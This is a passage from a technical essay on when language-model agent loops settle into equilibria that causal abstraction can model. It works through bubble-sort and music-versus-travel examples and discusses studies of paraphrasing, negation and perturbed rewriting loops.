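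But Dash's warning still applies to how researchers obtain such models. Data from settled rooms don't show that the action is the variable nobody should fix. A researcher can learn this from the step-by-step equations, or by fixing the action and watching whether the room settles. The step-by-step equations predict the effects of both adding a heater and overriding the agent. A researcher who has them can use an equilibrium model as a shortcut for the interventions under which the process settles.

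## Whether agent loops settle into equilibria that can be modelled

An equilibrium model would describe where an agent's behaviour ends up without following every step. Researchers can build one by merging the time steps of the unrolled model, which usually reintroduces cycles. The result is useful only if the agent settles before it stops, and still does so after the interventions of interest. Loops in which a language model keeps rewriting its own text partly meet these conditions, but agents that stop when they finish a task mostly don't.

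### Merging the steps of a sorting algorithm

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the merging of time steps with bubble sort, an algorithm that puts a list in order. In each pass, it compares the first two numbers and swaps them if the left one is larger, then does the same with the second and third, and so on to the end. It repeats the passes until nothing changes. Take the list (3, 2, 1):

- The first pass swaps 3 with 2 and then 3 with 1, giving (2, 1, 3).
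- The second pass swaps 2 with 1, giving (1, 2, 3).
- Every later pass leaves (1, 2, 3) as it is.

The detailed causal model has a variable for each position in the list after each pass. It also has variables for the result of each comparison and for the number that the algorithm is currently moving to the right. The model is acyclic because every value depends only on earlier ones. Geiger and colleagues simplify it with three operations:

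1. *Marginalization* removes variables and links their causes directly to their effects. Removing the comparisons and the moving numbers leaves only the list after each pass.
2. *Variable merge* combines several variables into one. All the values that a position takes after the first pass onwards become a single variable, the position's history. In the example, the histories are (2, 1, 1, …), (1, 2, 2, …) and (3, 3, 3, …).
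3. *Value merge* treats several values of a variable as the same value. Here, it replaces each history with the number at which it settles, so the three variables become 1, 2 and 3.

Merging the passes creates a cycle. The values at the first and second positions after the second pass each depend on the other position's value after the first pass, so the two positions' histories depend on each other. Each input list still has only one solution, because the original passes determine the entries in these histories one after another.

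The same operations turn the unrolled thermostat agent into its equilibrium model, with one variable for the settled reading and one for the settled action. In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues included a system that evolves over time among their examples of abstraction. In all these cases, the last operation requires histories that eventually settle. If a list alternated forever between two orders, its positions would have no settled values, and the alignment map would not apply to it.

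### Patching a merged variable

Merging time steps also changes which interventions a model can express. Suppose a researcher patches the first position in the run on (3, 2, 1) with values from a run on (6, 5, 4). The source run goes to (5, 4, 6) and then stays at (4, 5, 6), so its first position has the history (5, 4, 4, …). The researcher could copy one value, the whole history or the settled value:

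| What the researcher writes into the first position | List after each pass, with the patch | Settled list |
|---|---|---|
| 5, after the first pass only | (5, 1, 3), (1, 3, 5) | (1, 3, 5) |
| 5 after the first pass, then 4 after every later pass | (5, 1, 3), (4, 3, 5), (4, 4, 5) | (4, 4, 5) |
| 4 after every pass | (4, 1, 3), (4, 3, 4), (4, 4, 4) | (4, 4, 4) |

Fixing a merged variable sets its value at every pass and so can't represent the one-off patch. Both sustained patches hold the first position at 4 in the long run, but they produce different lists because one let a 5 into the list at the start. No model that keeps only settled values can predict both results. Geiger and colleagues' final model maps each input list to its sorted version, so it correctly predicts the effects of changing the input but can't predict those of these patches. The same problem could arise with an agent if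 a brief change to its goal made it save a file that it kept reading afterwards.

Patching an equilibrium model requires a unique solution both in the source run and after the patch. If the model's only equation is "another pass leaves the list unchanged", every sorted list satisfies it, and the researcher would not know whether to copy a 1 or a 4. Keeping the input list in the model solves this. For an agent with several equilibria, the researcher could keep the starting state in the model or specify another rule for choosing between them. If there is no equilibrium, the researcher has to return to the unrolled model and choose a step to copy from.

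### Whether the definition allows too much

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, object that Geiger and colleagues' notion of a cyclic model is "the weakest possible". It accepts essentially any function on the variables, without requiring a unique solution or, when some inputs are random, a well-defined probability distribution over the outputs. Lorenz and Tull's theory covers only acyclic models, though they consider systems that settle over time a good reason to extend it. They also note that nobody has found a simple way to exclude contradictory models while allowing both cycles and interventions that do more than fix a value. The simple models described in the previous section exclude contradictions only for interventions that fix values.

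The objection matters most when the low-level and high-level models both have cycles. If an intervention leaves neither model with a solution, the condition for causal abstraction holds because both solution sets are empty, even though neither model predicts anything.

By contrast, an unrolled agent has exactly one solution under any intervention once its inputs and random draws are given. To satisfy the condition, the high-level model must then also have exactly one solution for every intervention in the comparison. The permissive definition therefore causes few problems if researchers check an equilibrium model against the step-by-step process, and not just against another cyclic model.

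### Interventions with more than one meaning

The condition also assumes that researchers know which high-level intervention they have carried out. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that this can be unclear. In one of its examples, raising LDL cholesterol by 1 raises the average heart disease score by 2, while raising HDL cholesterol by 1 lowers the score by 1. Both actions raise total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL, by 1. A model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease, fitted to data without interventions, predicts that the score will rise by 0.5 in both cases.

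No experiment can refute a causal model if an action counts as the intended intervention only when its results match the model. Someone could use this circular rule to defend the cholesterol model by insisting that neither action was a proper intervention on total cholesterol. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under such a rule, every model that fits the observational data counts as valid. Similarly, if a patch to an agent's goal fades, a researcher could always say that the patch never really changed the goal.

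Jørgensen and colleagues argue that causal abstraction only moves the problem down a level. A high-level intervention has taken place if a matching low-level one has, but deciding whether the low-level one has may require a still more detailed model, and so on. They accept that this regress stops in neural networks, because there is no doubt about what it means to overwrite an activation. The stopping point is less clear in an agent's environment, where "the shop's website is slower" could describe a busy server or a new page design, and the agent might respond differently to each.

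The duration of an intervention can also be ambiguous, as in the sorting example. An intervention on an equilibrium model is therefore well defined only if the researcher states which mechanism changes, when the change starts and how long it lasts.

### Four conditions for an agent

An equilibrium model of an agent requires:

1. A state that can recur. The transcript grows at every step, so the complete state never repeats. The model has to use a summary, such as the current topic, unless the scaffold keeps the context below a fixed length.
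2. Convergence before the task ends. An equilibrium that the agent would reach after 1,000 steps is irrelevant to a task that takes 20.
3. Stability under the interventions of interest. The agent must settle under every sustained change that the model is meant to predict. To treat one-off changes as temporary, the model also needs the agent to return to its old equilibrium after them.
4. A stationary distribution instead of a single point, if the steps are random. Individual runs keep changing, but the share of runs in each state stays the same.

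A constructed example shows how a stationary distribution works. A model keeps extending a text that is about either music or travel. At each step, a text about music switches to travel with probability p = 0.1, and a text about travel switches to music with probability q = 0.3. The shares stop changing when equal numbers of texts switch in each direction. If m is the share about music:

p·m = q·(1 − m)
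m = q/(p + q) = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75

In the long run, 75% of the texts are about music at any given step, although individual texts keep switching topic. The distance from this equilibrium is multiplied by 1 − p − q = 0.6 at each step, so less than 1% of it remains after ten steps. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.03, the long-run share is also 75%, but 29% of the initial distance remains after 30 steps, so the loop may end before it gets close to its stationary distribution.

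The current topic is an incomplete state, however, if old passages that are still in the context affect the chance of switching.

### Loops that paraphrase and loops that negate

In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (December 2025), Tacheny looked for equilibria in two simple loops. Both started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In each loop, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rewrote the sentence 50 times, working from its previous output each time. In the paraphrasing loop, Tacheny prompted the model to make the sentence slightly more natural while keeping its meaning. In the negation loop, the model had to summarize the sentence and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

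Tacheny compared sentences by turning them into vectors and using a similarity score adjusted to match human judgements. A cluster is a stretch of the run in which consecutive sentences are similar and none is far from the cluster's centre, apart from a few outliers.

| | Paraphrasing | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous sentence | 0.82 to 0.95 | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the starting sentence | settles near 0.75 | mostly below 0.2 |
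| Clusters with a strict, medium and loose limit on distance | 5, 2 and 1 | 0, 0 and 0 |

The paraphrasing loop easily meets the first condition because its whole state is the current sentence, with no growing transcript. With the medium limit, the loop has one cluster up to iteration 18 and another from iteration 21 to the end, so it seems to settle after about 20 iterations.

But the wording keeps changing, and 9 of the last 30 iterations are outliers. A stationary distribution over similar sentences would describe this better than a fixed point, but a single run can't establish that distribution. The number of clusters also depends on the chosen limit, so "settled" only has a meaning once the researcher decides which differences to ignore.

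The negation loop shows no sign of settling, but the clustering method would miss a loop that alternated between two dissimilar sentences, because consecutive sentences would never be similar enough to form a cluster. The low similarity to the starting sentence shows that the loop did not keep returning to it, but the loop could have alternated between two other ideas. Comparing each sentence with the one two steps earlier would test this.

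Tacheny concludes that the prompt controls whether a loop settles. The evidence for a general rule is weak because it comes from two prompts, one model and one starting sentence, but the result is relevant to the third condition. Switching from the paraphrasing prompt to the negation prompt is a sustained intervention on the loop, and it appears to remove the equilibrium. A model of the paraphrasing loop's settled state could not predict the loop's behaviour after that change.

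### Moving a loop and keeping it moved

In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) disturbed loops while they ran, which Tacheny did not do. The loops had 30 steps and mostly used GPT-4o mini. In "append" loops, each output is added to a growing text, and in "replace" loops, it becomes the whole next input. Kaplanski inserted a passage at one step and later compared the run with an undisturbed run from the same prompt. For the main analysis, Kaplanski turned the last 4,000 characters of each run into a vector and clustered the vectors.

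Even without an insertion, two append runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. A stable distribution could explain this. In the music and travel example, the shares never change, yet two independent runs are on different topics with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%. But runs would also disagree if they got stuck in different clusters early on. There would then be several equilibria, with the one each run reaches determined by chance, instead of one distribution that every run samples over time. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by following undisturbed runs for longer and counting how often they change clusters.

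In append loops that kept only the last 12,000 characters, insertions raised the disagreement to at most about 67%, 32 percentage points above the baseline. Kaplanski rightly subtracts the baseline, but the difference is hard to interpret as the share of runs that the insertion moved. If an insertion in the constructed example permanently switched every text to travel, the disturbed runs would disagree with 75% of undisturbed runs. That is only 37.5 points more than before, although the insertion had completely changed the long-run behaviour. Comparing the share of runs in each cluster with and without the insertion would show the effect more directly.

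A difference at the last step also doesn't show that the insertion moved the loop to a different cluster and kept it there. Kaplanski therefore counted runs that left their cluster when the insertion arrived and were still outside it at the end. A stricter count included only runs that, at the end, were still in the cluster they had entered right after the insertion.

| What the loop keeps | Length of insertion | Still outside the old cluster | Still in the new cluster |
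|---|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters | 400 tokens | 36% | about 16% |
| Everything | 400 tokens | about 50% | below 50% |
| Everything | 1,500 tokens | 75–80% | 51% |

The result depends on what the loop keeps in its context. With limited memory, the inserted passage usually drops out before the last step. With full memory, the model can reread it at every later step, so a single insertion permanently changes the model's input. The higher rates with full memory therefore don't show that a temporary change moved the loop to another equilibrium. To test that, a researcher could delete the passage a few steps later and see whether the loop returned to its original cluster. The replies already written under the passage's influence would stay in the context. If the loop did not return, those replies would be enough to keep it in the new cluster.

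The 36% also needs to be compared with the rate at which undisturbed runs leave their cluster over the same steps, which is probably above zero. The 35% disagreement between pairs of runs at the end can't serve as this baseline because it measures something different.

Thirty steps may also be too few for a loop to reach equilibrium. With full memory, the share of runs still in the new cluster at step 30 fell from 51% for insertions of 1,500 tokens to 32% for 2,000, then rose to 41% for 3,000. Kaplanski attributes about half of this dip to the timing of that first measurement, when the text was mostly the insertion rather than the model's response to it. After another 50 steps, the dip had shrunk from 14.3 to 3.9 percentage points, and its confidence interval included zero.

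How stable a loop is depends on the update rule as well as the model. In replace loops, the inserted passage became the entire next state, which guaranteed an immediate move. Nearly every run ended in a different cluster, so these loops looked much easier to move. When Kaplanski showed the model the passage for one step without making it the next state, only 12–32% of runs ended in a different cluster.

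Both studies used small models that are old by the standards of late 2026, so their exact rates may not apply to current agents. Their clusters also describe what a text is about, not whether it is correct or what an agent would do next.

### A paraphrasing loop and a web agent

Both studies also differ from most practical uses of agents in that their loops had no task to finish. The four conditions look quite different for an agent that searches a car dealer's website for a 2022 Tesla and stops when it finds one:

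| Condition | Paraphrasing loop | Web agent |
|---|---|---|
| A state that can recur | Met, because the state is one sentence | A page can recur, but the agent's history is longer each time |
| Convergence before the end | Roughly met after 20 of 50 iterations | Usually not met, because progress means changing the state until the task is done |
| Stability under interventions | Lost after a change of prompt | Doubtful, because one action can permanently change the website |
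| A stationary distribution | Plausible over similar sentences | Trivial, because finished runs stay finished |

If the web agent had a 20% chance of finishing at each step, only about 1% of runs would last more than 20 steps, the number the paraphrasing loop needed to settle. A web agent that settles before finishing may be stuck, for example because it keeps clicking a button that does nothing.

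The finished state is technically an equilibrium, since nothing changes afterwards, but it covers both an agent that bought the right car and one that gave up. A model could keep "succeeded" and "failed" as separate final states, and it would then be useful to ask how the agent's decisions affect the chance of reaching each. Answering that requires modelling the steps before the end, just as explaining a looped transformer's answer requires studying the loops before convergence.

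Agents that run indefinitely are better candidates for equilibrium models. An agent that keeps a support queue short by assigning staff resembles the thermostat. The queue can return to the same length, there is no final step, and a scaffold can limit how much history the agent reads. Researchers would still have to check that the queue settles after each change they want to study, such as fixing the number of staff.

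### What an equilibrium model gains and loses

When the conditions hold, an equilibrium model predicts the long-run effects of an intervention without a simulation. In the music and travel example, suppose a sustained steering intervention doubles p, the chance of switching from music to travel, from 0.1 to 0.2. The long-run music share then falls from 75% to 0.3/0.5, or 60%. For the support agent, a similar model could predict how a new target would affect the average queue over the coming months.

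As with the weights on springs, the model does not predict how long the effect takes to appear. It also leaves out temporary effects, such as the response of a perfectly adapted variable.

An equilibrium model also can't show how likely a single irreversible action is during a task, which is a more serious loss. Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of deleting an important file at each step and another has a 0.1% chance, and neither can restore it. In the long run, both agents will almost certainly have deleted the file, so their equilibrium models are identical. Over a task of 100 steps, the chance of deletion is 63% for the first agent and 10% for the second. An equilibrium model would show no effect from a patch that turned the first agent into the second, even though the patch would prevent most of the deletions during the task.
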